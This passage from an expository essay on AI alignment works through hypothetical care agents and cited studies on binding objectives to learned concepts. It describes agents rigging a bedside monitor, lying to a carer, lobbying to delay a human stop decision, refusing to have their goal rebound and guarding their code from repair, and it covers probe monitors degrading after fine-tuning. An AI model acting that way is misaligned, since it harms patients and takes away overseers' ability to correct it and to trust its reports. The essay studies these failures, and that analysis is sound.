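V(zₜ) is the value of the current latent state, Rₜ is the reward that follows, and V(zₜ₊₁) is the value of the next state. γ discounts later rewards, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 when its owner smiles, and it gives the state "her sister is on the phone" a value of 2. During a call she smiles, and the next state has a value of 0. With η at 0.1, the value of the phone call rises to 2 + 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 2.8. After enough calls, the robot will value the call before any smile appears.

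The two evaluators can assess different things. An agent may receive a reward when it encounters by chance a pattern for which it has no variable, but it cannot want that pattern or plan for it. Conversely, a person can like the idea that the universe is infinite, which no ordinary reward function could assess.

Rewards only loosely indicate which variable should acquire value. A penalty for every detected lie is equally consistent with a dislike of lying and a dislike of getting caught. Valuing the reward signal itself is consistent with any history of rewards. The learning rule can also assign credit to the wrong cause. The essay's human example is Lisa Feldman Barrett, who mistook butterflies in her stomach on a date for love when she was coming down with flu.

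This value function passes the test for a pointer objective, because if an experimenter changes the robot's estimate that the sister is on the phone and holds its observations fixed, the evaluation changes accordingly. But as long as the smile detector supplies the rewards, learning moves the values towards a forecast of smiles. A pained smile still raises the value of whatever came before it. The robot can value abstract things under this arrangement, but the detector still influences which ones, much as innate drives may do in animals.

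### Setting the binding by hand

Some researchers would rather connect the objective directly to the right variable. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a 2022 essay, proposes a method it calls retargeting the search. Engineers would use interpretability tools, which read a network's internal workings, to find the AI's own concept of the intended target and the process it uses to search for plans. They would then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

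The proposal makes two assumptions about the AI. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, so the AI will have a concept that matches the target. The second is that the AI contains a general-purpose search, which *What's General-Purpose Search* defines as a process that takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan. The goal would then be separate from the AI's knowledge, like an address typed into a navigation system, so the AI could use all its existing skill to pursue a new goal.

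Readers of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* disputed the second assumption. One objected that no system can use 10¹⁵ operations to compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of a system's skill must lie in rules of thumb for choosing which few plans to consider, and those rules may suit only the old goal. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose methods for judging who is winning would not help if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible.

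The essay's author replied that many rules of thumb depend on the surroundings, not the goal. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a rough guide to any destination. Retargeting would also change only the "outermost call", the top-level goal, and leave the AI free to set itself subgoals. The author pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first critic accepted that an AI could be built this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialised. The colleague's career shows that a general search is possible, but not how much of an AI's skill would survive a change of goal, which is what the Stockfish objection is about.

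The essay also describes other difficulties. The AI may have no single concept that matches the target, so engineers would probably have to build the target from several of its concepts, and do so repeatedly throughout training. The author guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values", and would not trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

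*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that engineers could read a system's world model, choose a target in it and train a new decision-maker on top, without having to find the system's own search process. This requires the system to keep everything it knows about a subject together. Early experiments suggested that language models do not. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome. The essay predicts that more capable systems will have unified world models.

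A 2023 plan links an AI's goal to a learned concept through the AI's value function. The plan is for AI that learns roughly as brains may, with one part producing thoughts and another giving each thought a positive or negative value. Its analogy is a person who hears their hero call the moon wonderful and from then on loves everything to do with the moon. Engineers would let an AI learn about the world, find the internal activity that corresponds to "human flourishing", and give that activity a very high value. The plan's proponent rates it as mediocre and cannot say whether it would lead to a good future.

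This plan works by raising the value of a concept, so it needs no separate slot for a goal. It assumes that the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts, so that the thought of a moon poster gets some of its appeal from "moon" and some from "poster". Raising the value of one concept then changes the appeal of everything the AI might do that involves it. But the new value has to outweigh the AI's other values. If engineers set all the others to zero, the AI might neglect even to charge its battery. The plan would therefore let useful habits regain some value from the goal they serve, at the risk that the habits will eventually compete with that goal.

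Finding the concept is another weak point. Engineers might play videos in which people say "human flourishing" and record the AI's internal activity, but that activity could represent someone saying the words rather than the concept itself, so they would need to check what else triggers it. They would also have to make the change after the AI understands the concept but before it can resist. If later learning splits the concept, the plan offers no control over which parts keep the value.

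Under the plan, an AI that valued flourishing would not deceive itself, because it would judge rewriting its own beliefs by its present values and reject it, just as someone who loves the moon would not protect a paper disc taped to the ceiling. A critic replied that people make this sort of mistake all the time, because nobody can care about a difference they cannot perceive. A robot with a single variable for all smiling faces would value pained smiles as highly as happy ones, and no change to its values could correct that until its model learned to tell them apart.

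## A worked comparison as prediction improves

A care agent looks after one patient. It can treat the patient, do nothing, or rig the bedside monitor so that its light always shows green. The designers' target is H, the event that the patient is well. An unrigged monitor shows green with probability 0.9 if the patient is well and 0.1 if not. Treatment leaves the patient well with probability 0.8, so the chance of green after treatment is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

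| Action | Chance that the patient is well | Chance of a green light |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Rig the monitor | 0.3 | 1.00 |

Two agents share a world model. The *feature agent* has a hard-wired objective that scores 1 for a green light and 0 for a red one. The *pointer agent* has an objective that reads H, so it scores each action by the model's predicted probability of health. The table never changes, but the agents learn it gradually.

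### Stage 1: a poor model of health

At first the model predicts the light well and health badly. It correctly predicts a green light with probability 0.74 after treatment and 0.34 without it, and it treats tampering with the monitor the same as doing nothing. It estimates health at 0.5 whatever the agent does.

The feature agent treats, because 0.74 is more than 0.34, and the patient is well with probability 0.8. The pointer agent has the right objective but no reason to prefer any action. If it chooses at random, the patient is well with probability (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.47.

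The pointer agent would do even worse if its model had the effect of treatment backwards. It would never treat, and the figure would be 0.3. Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that inaccurate models cause failures much simpler than self-deception. Its example is a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

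The pointer agent doesn't need accurate numbers to do better, only the right order. It would treat if the model estimated 0.45 for treatment and 0.4 for everything else. It could also get the exact figures from the light, if it knew how reliable the monitor was:

P(H | action) = (P(green | action) − 0.1) / 0.8

This gives 0.8 for treatment and 0.3 for doing nothing. At this stage, the model lacks the connection between the light and the patient.

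### Stage 2: a good model of health and an unsuspected monitor

Once the model includes that connection, both agents treat the patient, who does equally well with either. The feature agent values treatment at 0.74 and both doing nothing and rigging at 0.34. For the pointer agent, the values are 0.8 and 0.3. Both rankings match the target, which puts treatment first and ties the other two actions.

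A designer who saw only which action each agent chose could not tell the pointer agent from the feature agent. They differ only over patients whose light is wrong. Of every 100 treated patients, about two are ill under a green light and eight are well under a red one. The pointer agent could use other evidence, such as what the patient says, to identify some of these cases. The feature agent might understand the same evidence perfectly and still count the two ill patients as successes because their lights are green.

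### Stage 3: the agents discover that they can rig the monitor

Now the model learns that crossing two wires turns the light green permanently. The feature agent predicts a 1.00 chance of a green light if it rigs the monitor and 0.74 if it treats the patient, so it rigs the monitor, and the patient's chance of being well falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Its objective hasn't changed and its model is more accurate, but it now gets only one of the two comparisons right. The pointer agent compares the patient's chance of being well, which is 0.3 after rigging and 0.8 after treatment, so it still treats.

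The pointer agent is safe only if its model has also learned that a rigged light carries no information about the patient. Suppose the model has learned that crossing the wires produces green lights, but still interprets them as if the monitor were unrigged. One green reading would raise its estimate of the probability of health from 0.3 to 0.79, and a second, if it treated the readings as independent, would raise it to 0.97. The agent might then conclude that crossing wires cures people and prefer that to treatment. A careful learner could notice the error, because an unrigged monitor can't show green more than 90% of the time. For a light that is always green, the formula above gives an impossible probability of health, 1.125.

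### Delusion boxes and tampered inputs

The rigged monitor is a simple case of what Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, called a delusion box: any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. They considered an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 as part of what it observes. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least p, because a working box can supply a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

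p > 1 / (2 − r)

When r is 0.74, the threshold is about 0.79. The care agent needs even less confidence. If rigging fails, the monitor still reports accurately and the patient goes untreated, so rigging is worth p + 0.34(1 − p), which exceeds 0.74 when p is above about 0.61.

Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose goal is defined by its observations would also use the box, and so would an agent that tries to predict its observations, because it can easily predict the ones it writes itself. They expected a knowledge-seeking agent not to use the box constantly, because signals it has written itself teach it nothing about the world. These arguments are informal and concern idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They don't apply to objectives computed from a learned model, which is why Hibbard could prove that his agent would not tamper with its sensors.

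Using the box can also give an agent a reason to protect its own code. Ring and Orseau considered agents whose code the environment can alter. In a simplified case, the best strategy for a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent that wants only to preserve its code. The reward-seeking agent already gets the maximum reward, so it only has to prevent interference. By the same reasoning, the feature agent would have a motive to stop a nurse from repairing the monitor.

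*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tampering with the input to a reward function from tampering with the function itself. An agent that rigs the monitor changes the input, while one that rewrites its own code so that red lights also score 1 changes the function. The paper traces the causal routes by which an action can affect the score. For the feature agent, one route runs from the wires to the light and directly to the score. For the pointer agent, the light can affect the score only by informing the agent's later decisions, which affect the patient's health. The paper shows that the agent's only reason to influence the light in that situation is to make it more informative, so the pointer agent has a reason to keep the monitor accurate.

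A designer who anticipated rigging could also fix the feature agent by subtracting more than 0.26 from its score whenever it crossed the wires. But the penalty would not cover methods the designer hadn't thought of, such as attaching the monitor's sensors to a healthy visitor. A reward function that read the agent's whole history could cover those methods too, though according to the same analysis, if the function rewarded only one course of action, it would usually be easier to program the agent to take that course.

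### Stage 4: a pointer to the wrong variable

Suppose the designers bind the objective to a different latent variable, "the carer believes the patient is well". The carer examines the patient in person and judges correctly nine times in ten, whether the patient is well or ill. The chance that the carer believes the patient is well is 0.74 after treatment and 0.34 without it, the same as for the honest light. Rigging the monitor doesn't change these probabilities, because the carer doesn't look at it.

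Now suppose the agent can also deceive the carer with a false story that works 95% of the time and does nothing for the patient. The agent lies because 0.95 is higher than 0.74, and the patient's chance of being well falls to 0.3, as it did when the feature agent rigged the monitor. This can happen even if the agent's model is perfect and includes the fact that the patient is probably ill. The objective is still a pointer, but understanding the carer better makes the agent better at lying.

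Designers could easily make this mistake. Suppose they choose the variable that best matches the carer's sincere reports from a period without deception. The patient's health matches 90% of the reports, but the carer's belief matches all of them because the reports record what the carer believes, so the designers choose the wrong variable.

Holtman (2020) simulated an agent with a similar incentive to influence people's decisions in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. The agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop petrol car production, and loses 2 for each one it builds after that. Electric cars always earn 1. If the agent doesn't try to influence the public, they press the button after six time steps. At any step, it can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay. When each round of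 lobbying delayed the decision by half a step, the agent lobbied from the start. When each round delayed it by one and a half steps or more, the public never pressed the button in the factory's 25-step lifetime. The agent predicted the public's behaviour perfectly and used that knowledge to delay or prevent the decision. Holtman also warns that agents that learn from human corrections have an incentive to manipulate the people who correct them.

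Pointing a goal at a latent variable therefore helps only if the variable is the right one, and even a correct pointer may fail if the model later splits "health" into two concepts.

### When the model is wrong in the agent's favour

A pointer agent bound to H still chooses by its estimates of H, and planning tends to favor estimates that are too high. Suppose the care agent can also choose from 20 untested drugs, each of which actually leaves the patient well half the time. The model has little data on them, so each has a one in ten chance of being estimated above standard treatment's 0.8. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one drug looks better than the treatment is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, compared with 41% for five drugs. The more options the agent considers, the more likely it is to replace a good treatment with an overrated one.

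Holtman describes this as an incentive to find and exploit the "prediction noise" in the weak parts of a world model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) observed such exploitation in an agent trained entirely inside a learned model of a video game. The agent had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early runs, it found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which worked only in the model.

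They then varied how random the model was. With very little randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for random play. The monsters in that model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent didn't need to search for errors. With more randomness, it averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. Even more randomness made the model too difficult to learn from, and the average in the real game fell to 753. The problem persists in newer systems. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that planning with a learned model can favour unfamiliar inputs for which the model's predictions are wrongly optimistic.

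Better prediction reduces these errors but rarely removes them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, in the opposite order to reality. It proves that when an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable, unless it ranks all the policies correctly or treats them all as equally good. Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without risking a large one. The limit is

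( 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2

Here ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state. The result is an effective number of steps, which depends on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. With ε at 1, an error of 0.01 allows 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about nine times as far therefore requires a model 100 times as accurate, so designers who have the agent plan much further ahead as predictions improve may be no safer. The proofs assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, so they don't directly cover hidden variables such as health.

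Feature agents that plan also have this weakness, since they can overestimate the chance of a green light. But they see the light afterwards and can correct the forecast. The pointer agent never sees health directly. If it estimates a drug's success rate at 0.85 when the truth is 0.5, it will expect green lights 78% of the time and see them 50% of the time, which should reveal the error after a few dozen patients. But if the drug also steadies the pulse that the monitor measures, the lights may stay green and the agent may never discover the error.

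### Discounting uncertain predictions

Holtman's remedy is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is and reduce the value of actions whose outcomes are very uncertain. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from a fixed set of data, subtracts a penalty from the reward. For the care agent, the corresponding formula is

score = P(H | action) − λ · u(action)

where u measures the model's uncertainty about its own prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty. This differs from the ordinary risk that a treatment will fail. A success rate of 0.8 based on thousands of patients leaves a 20% risk of failure but little doubt about the 0.8.

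That doubt is hard to measure. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, points out that a single network tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. A common solution is to train several models and see how much they disagree. Suppose their estimates for the standard treatment average 0.8 and differ by at most 0.04, while those for a new drug average 0.85 and differ by up to 0.3. If u is that difference and λ is 0.1, the drug scores 0.82 and the treatment 0.796, so the agent chooses the drug. If λ is 1, the drug scores 0.55 and the treatment 0.76, so it chooses the treatment. But with λ at 1, a drug whose estimates differ by 0.3 can never score above 0.7, so the agent would reject it even if it were a cure.

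Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, found the same trade-off when they used a learned model to train a four-legged robot to walk. With λ at 0.5 or below, the robot did well in the model but often collided with things or failed to walk when tested outside it. With λ at 2 or above, it stood still or barely moved. It learned to walk effectively with λ at 1, though the team warns that the right value may vary from task to task.

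*MOPO* guarantees that its agent will do about as well as any policy that stays where the model's estimated uncertainty, u, is low, as long as u does not understate the model's errors. Using disagreement between models as u can't ensure that this condition holds. If all the care agent's models learned from the same patients, they might all mistake a steady pulse for health, and because they agreed, u would be low despite the error.

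Another approach is to correct the model itself. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing people pairs of sequences imagined by the model and asking which is more realistic. They don't ask which is more successful because a judge might then prefer a sequence in which the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. In tests on 10-by-10 mazes, with a program standing in for the human judges, 1,600 comparisons raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. The method relies on people's ability to spot obvious physical impossibilities, but a forecast that a useless drug will cure a patient may look realistic to them.

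## When the world model changes its concepts

A care agent's objective reads the variable "health". In every case the agent has met, patients who lost their symptoms had also lost the disease. As its world model improves, the agent learns that a patient can lose one without losing the other, and it replaces "health" with two variables, "no symptoms" and "disease gone". Meanwhile, a new drug becomes available that clears the symptoms in all patients and the disease in 20% of them. The existing cure clears the symptoms in 70% of patients and the disease in 90%.

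All these estimates may be right, but the model now outputs two numbers where the objective takes one. The agent's choice depends on the rule that replaces the old variable.

| What replaces "health" | New drug | Cure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No symptoms" alone | 1.0 | 0.7 | Drug |
| "Disease gone" alone | 0.2 | 0.9 | Cure |
| The average of the two | 0.6 | 0.8 | Cure |
| Both together | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.7 | Cure |
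| At least one of the two | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | Drug, or a tie |

(The ranges appear because we can't tell from the figures how many patients still have both their symptoms and the disease after the cure.) If the average is weighted unequally, either the drug or the cure can score higher. With a weight of w on symptoms and 1 − w on the disease, the drug scores 0.2 + 0.8w and the cure scores 0.9 − 0.2w, so the drug scores higher when w is above 0.7.

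The agent's past experience can't show which rule is right. All five give 1 to a patient with neither symptoms nor disease and 0 to a patient with both, and the agent had never met any other kind. The designers' labels from that period don't help because they cover only these two kinds of patient. More medical research would make the numbers in the table more precise, but it would not show what the designers meant by "health".

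An agent with a hard-wired objective never faces this choice. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises the signal in its reward channel whatever it comes to believe. But if the care agent's reward came from a monitor that responds to symptoms, the agent would choose the drug even after learning about the disease.

### A binding left behind

Sometimes the old variable survives and a better one forms beside it. Suppose the early model's closest variable to health was "the patient looks comfortable", and training bound the objective to it. Later the model forms the variable "the patient's organs are working", which is much closer to what the designers meant. The designers offer to move the binding to the new variable. The agent predicts that if the binding stays, 90% of its patients will be comfortable and 50% will have working organs. If the binding moves,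 it predicts that 60% will be comfortable and 90% will have working organs.

The agent judges the offer by its present objective, which reads comfort, so it compares 0.9 with 0.6 and prefers to stay as it is. Its world model may accurately represent that its designers meant the other variable, but its objective gives it no reason to correct the mistake. Better prediction therefore doesn't improve tracking in this case.

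The argument assumes that the binding records only which variable the goal points to. An agent like Hibbard's instead matches a description to its model. If it repeated that search as the model grew, it could switch to a better variable without having to want the change. The result would then depend heavily on the description. A description compiled from photographs of patients in bed might always fit "comfortable" better than "organs working". Designers can also change the binding, through further training or by hand, if the agent lets them.

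### When the concept stays but its location moves

An address can fail even if no better concept has appeared, because the old concept may have moved. In a neural network, a concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activations. Researchers find this direction with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations trained to detect whether the concept is present. A probe frozen after training is a fair stand-in for a binding.

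Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models to detect four things, such as harmful requests and private information. He then updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. He measured the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop. Storing the models' weights less precisely caused large drops in at most 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new data, caused them in 43% of tests with the most common method. It left about 14% of the probes below 0.70, Duan's minimum for a usable monitor.

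That kind of fine-tuning typically caused a modest loss of about 0.04, but the loss varied widely by concept. Across all the updates, probes for private information had large drops in 57% of tests, compared with only 8% for refusal probes. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. The models still represented the difference between private information and other text, but along a different direction.

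Longer training can do more damage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps, but the information was still there. Dingeto ran the earlier and later versions of the model on the same inputs and fitted a map between their activity, without labels showing which inputs contained the concept. The map restored the probe's performance in all nine cases. Rotating the old directions recovered only about half of the loss, and the rest required stretching some of them. In Duan's tests, a realignment that also used no labels repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it.

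Other directions change little in the later stages of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks a probe for a model's awareness of being tested through the training stages of OLMo, a family of openly published models. After the basic training on text, the probe's direction turned by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 in the larger, then by less than 4 degrees across the later stages.

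A frozen probe that fails as a monitor would also fail as the input to an objective. The repairs are encouraging, but they require someone to keep a copy of the old network and notice that the binding needs repair. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also reports that the direction that best reads a concept is not the one that best changes a model's behaviour related to that concept. When directions were transferred between models from three families, reading directions kept most of their performance, while steering directions lost more of their effect in most pairs. Engineers who found a direction for "human flourishing" with a probe and transferred it to a new system could confirm that it still read the concept correctly, yet have little influence on what the system did.

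### Translating the objective

A map between two versions of a network works well when both contain the concept. De Blanc tried to transfer an objective between models whose states differ. In his models, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. A table Tˣ gives the probability of each next state after action x, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has a utility for every state of its old model but none for the states of its new one.

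His solution is a function φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. A new state's utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t), summed over the old states t

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second function, ψ, that goes from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. One should be able to start in the new model, translate into the old one, predict the effect of an action there and translate back, and get roughly what the new model would have predicted directly:

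T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ, and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

The same must hold in the opposite direction. A program adjusts φ and ψ to minimize the total mismatch. It does not use the names of the states, and two models with the same structure should translate into each other exactly.

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, and the second and fourth new locations with the second and third old ones. It divided the new middle location almost equally between the second and third old locations. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and the other locations got 0, which agrees with common sense.

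The example is an easy one because the agent observes something at the right-hand end that it observes nowhere else, so an objective defined on what the agent sees would have given the same answer. If the goal had been the second location from the left, the new middle location would have received a utility of about 0.5, although nobody had judged it half as good as the goal.

The medical split is even harder. A patient who has the disease without symptoms looks healthy to the agent today but may relapse next month, as an ill patient might. De Blanc's rule for matching observations would tend to map this state to the old "healthy", and his rule for matching transitions would tend to map it to the old "ill". The outcome would depend on which predictive mismatch was larger, which has no particular connection with why anyone wanted the patient to be healthy.

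De Blanc called his method ad hoc, limited it to finite models, and said it would take too much computation for large ones. It doesn't cover an agent whose sensors change or whose new model is continuous. He also suggested that programmers might translate the utility function into a family of possible models before switching the agent on, so that the agent would always have a usable utility function. The family would have to include whatever model the agent later adopted.

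### Concepts that other models must share

A designer could avoid some of this trouble by tying the objective to a concept that later models are certain to keep. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent can be sure that another has its concept. Its two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

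The condition they call mediation is that Λ accounts for everything that connects the two parts. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy requires that either part be enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature is their standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two separate regions gives the temperature of both. Once the temperature is known, the movements of the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other.

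The theorem assumes that Bob's variable, whatever it is, also satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Because Bob's variable satisfies mediation, it must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice's variable is natural, it can be worked out from either part, so it belongs to what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, or X₂. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each part determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

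Real concepts meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their example, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does it again. The two results nearly always agree, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. Someone who thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias can therefore recover Carol's cruder concept with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

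The result is hard to apply to an agent that is learning, because it assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same things. Let Alice be the care agent before the discovery and Bob the same agent after it. Let X₁ be the patient's account of their symptoms and X₂ an accurate blood test for the disease. In the old model, "health" was a natural latent because either source determined it and nothing else connected them. The new model predicts that only 20% of the patients who feel well on the new drug will have a clear blood test. For those patients, feeling well leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the disease. The bound becomes 1.44 bits, which is useless because a yes-or-no variable never carries more than one bit.

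The old and new models still agree about patients who never took the drug, and for them the theorem guarantees a translation from the new concepts to the old. But the guarantee doesn't cover combinations that never occur among these patients, such as having the disease without symptoms. All five rules in the table above are valid translations of "health" for the old cases. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same restriction to scientific theories, where they say an old concept carries forward insofar as the old theory predicted correctly.

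Their result could still help a designer who chose the two observations carefully. "Disease gone" is a natural latent over a blood test today and a scan next month, and "no symptoms" is a natural latent over what the patient says this morning and this evening. Both remain natural latents after the discovery of the new drug, so the designer can select either concept by choosing which observations it has to explain. That takes some foresight, because before the discovery all four observations seemed to measure the same thing.

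Natural latents also don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on the subject for returning to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and rarely covering friendship, loyalty or goodness. One of its readers suggested honesty as a test case. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but people don't usually call it dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard ants as creatures they communicate with. If honesty applies only between rough equals, a machine far more intelligent than people might have the concept but not apply it to its dealings with them.

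### Do better models become more alike?

Wentworth and Lorell cite experiments as well as proofs. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks, as they become more capable, come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. If improvement leads every model to the same concepts, then an agent's concepts ought to stabilize as it learns, and a goal bound to them late enough would stay bound.

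One test uses captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to the picture's caption. They count how many of those ten captions belong to the ten pictures. Other tests compare the similarities among all the pictures with those among all the captions. Huh and colleagues found that both kinds of agreement rose with the models' ability.

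Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the rise in similarity came from how it was measured. Global measures can give unrelated wide networks high similarity scores, and searching for the best-matching pair of layers produces higher scores by chance in deep networks. They shuffled the captions to estimate the similarity expected by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its global similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly represent the same things as close to each other, but not at the same distances.

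Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend in language models kept its original direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Even the agreement about neighbours is disputed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that it collapses when the test includes many more pictures, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attributed at least part of the collapse to the test, because a picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection, so the models have to agree about finer differences. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that relations between items also converge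 across the whole collection, and measures this with the shortest network of links that joins every item. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeated the local one.

Agreement about neighbours would not help the care agent much, because a cured patient and one whose symptoms have gone may be close neighbours in every model, and the agent must tell them apart to choose between the drug and the cure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that similar activity in two networks does not determine what that activity is about. Without some criterion for that, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared concept.

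### Where models' concepts differ from people's

Models could also converge with one another on concepts that people don't share. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, tested the boundaries of everyday concepts with questions that nobody would normally ask, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. A model can answer sensible questions by recalling its training text, but there is little text about olives as vehicles. Some models classed "words" as vehicles or clothing, and some classed things from harmless categories as weapons. The study also traces how such mistakes lead to unsafe behaviour. An agent told to keep weapons away from a patient would act on its own concept of a weapon, even where that differed from the concept people use.

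Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) made a more systematic comparison for abstract concepts in *The Grounding Gap*. They gave 21 language models an old psychological task, listing what comes to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four kinds, such as sensations, feelings and verbal associations, and compared the models' mix for each word with people's. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models matched people no better than smaller ones.

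The gap shrank in another experiment, where the researchers asked models directly to rate how strongly each of 751 nouns was connected with emotion, morality, colour and 11 other qualities. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it unprompted. An objective based on what a model spontaneously associates with "well-being" could differ a good deal from one based on its answers to careful questions about well-being.

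*The One-Word Census* (2026) found a similar mixture when 105 models each named a member of a category. In 14 categories with full data for people, people also gave 92% of the models' favourite answers, but models and people had the same most popular answer in only five. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people said "orange" first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange". These experiments measure what models say, and a model's internal variables might be closer to people's than its answers are, or further away.

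### Will an agent look after its own goal?

An agent that cares about its goal has a reason to handle a change in its concepts sensibly. In *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, Ruthenis (2022) expects that an AI capable of understanding its own training and interfering with it will protect its goal and work out what the goal "really means" in terms of its new understanding. His evidence is that people didn't keep evolution's goal of spreading their genes, but they kept human values through enormous changes in knowledge and try to protect those values from the future.

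Readers disputed the evidence. One pointed out that people 500 years ago burned cats for entertainment and would have managed the galaxy badly by modern standards. This reader argued that love, jokes and healthy trees look like the essential human values only because they lasted. Others replied that people of the past would have given up cruelty if they had reflected long enough, or that much apparent disagreement is about how to achieve safety and happiness, which everybody wants. Ruthenis apparently said in a later comment that he held the original claim less strongly than before.

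Even if Ruthenis is right about the motive, that motive doesn't determine which translation to use. A care agent determined to stay faithful to "health" would find that five rules fit equally well with everything it had valued. Ruthenis lists translation as an unsolved problem, and warns that an agent might misunderstand what it wants and then make the misunderstanding permanent. An agent that had settled on "no symptoms" would defend that choice with the same determination.

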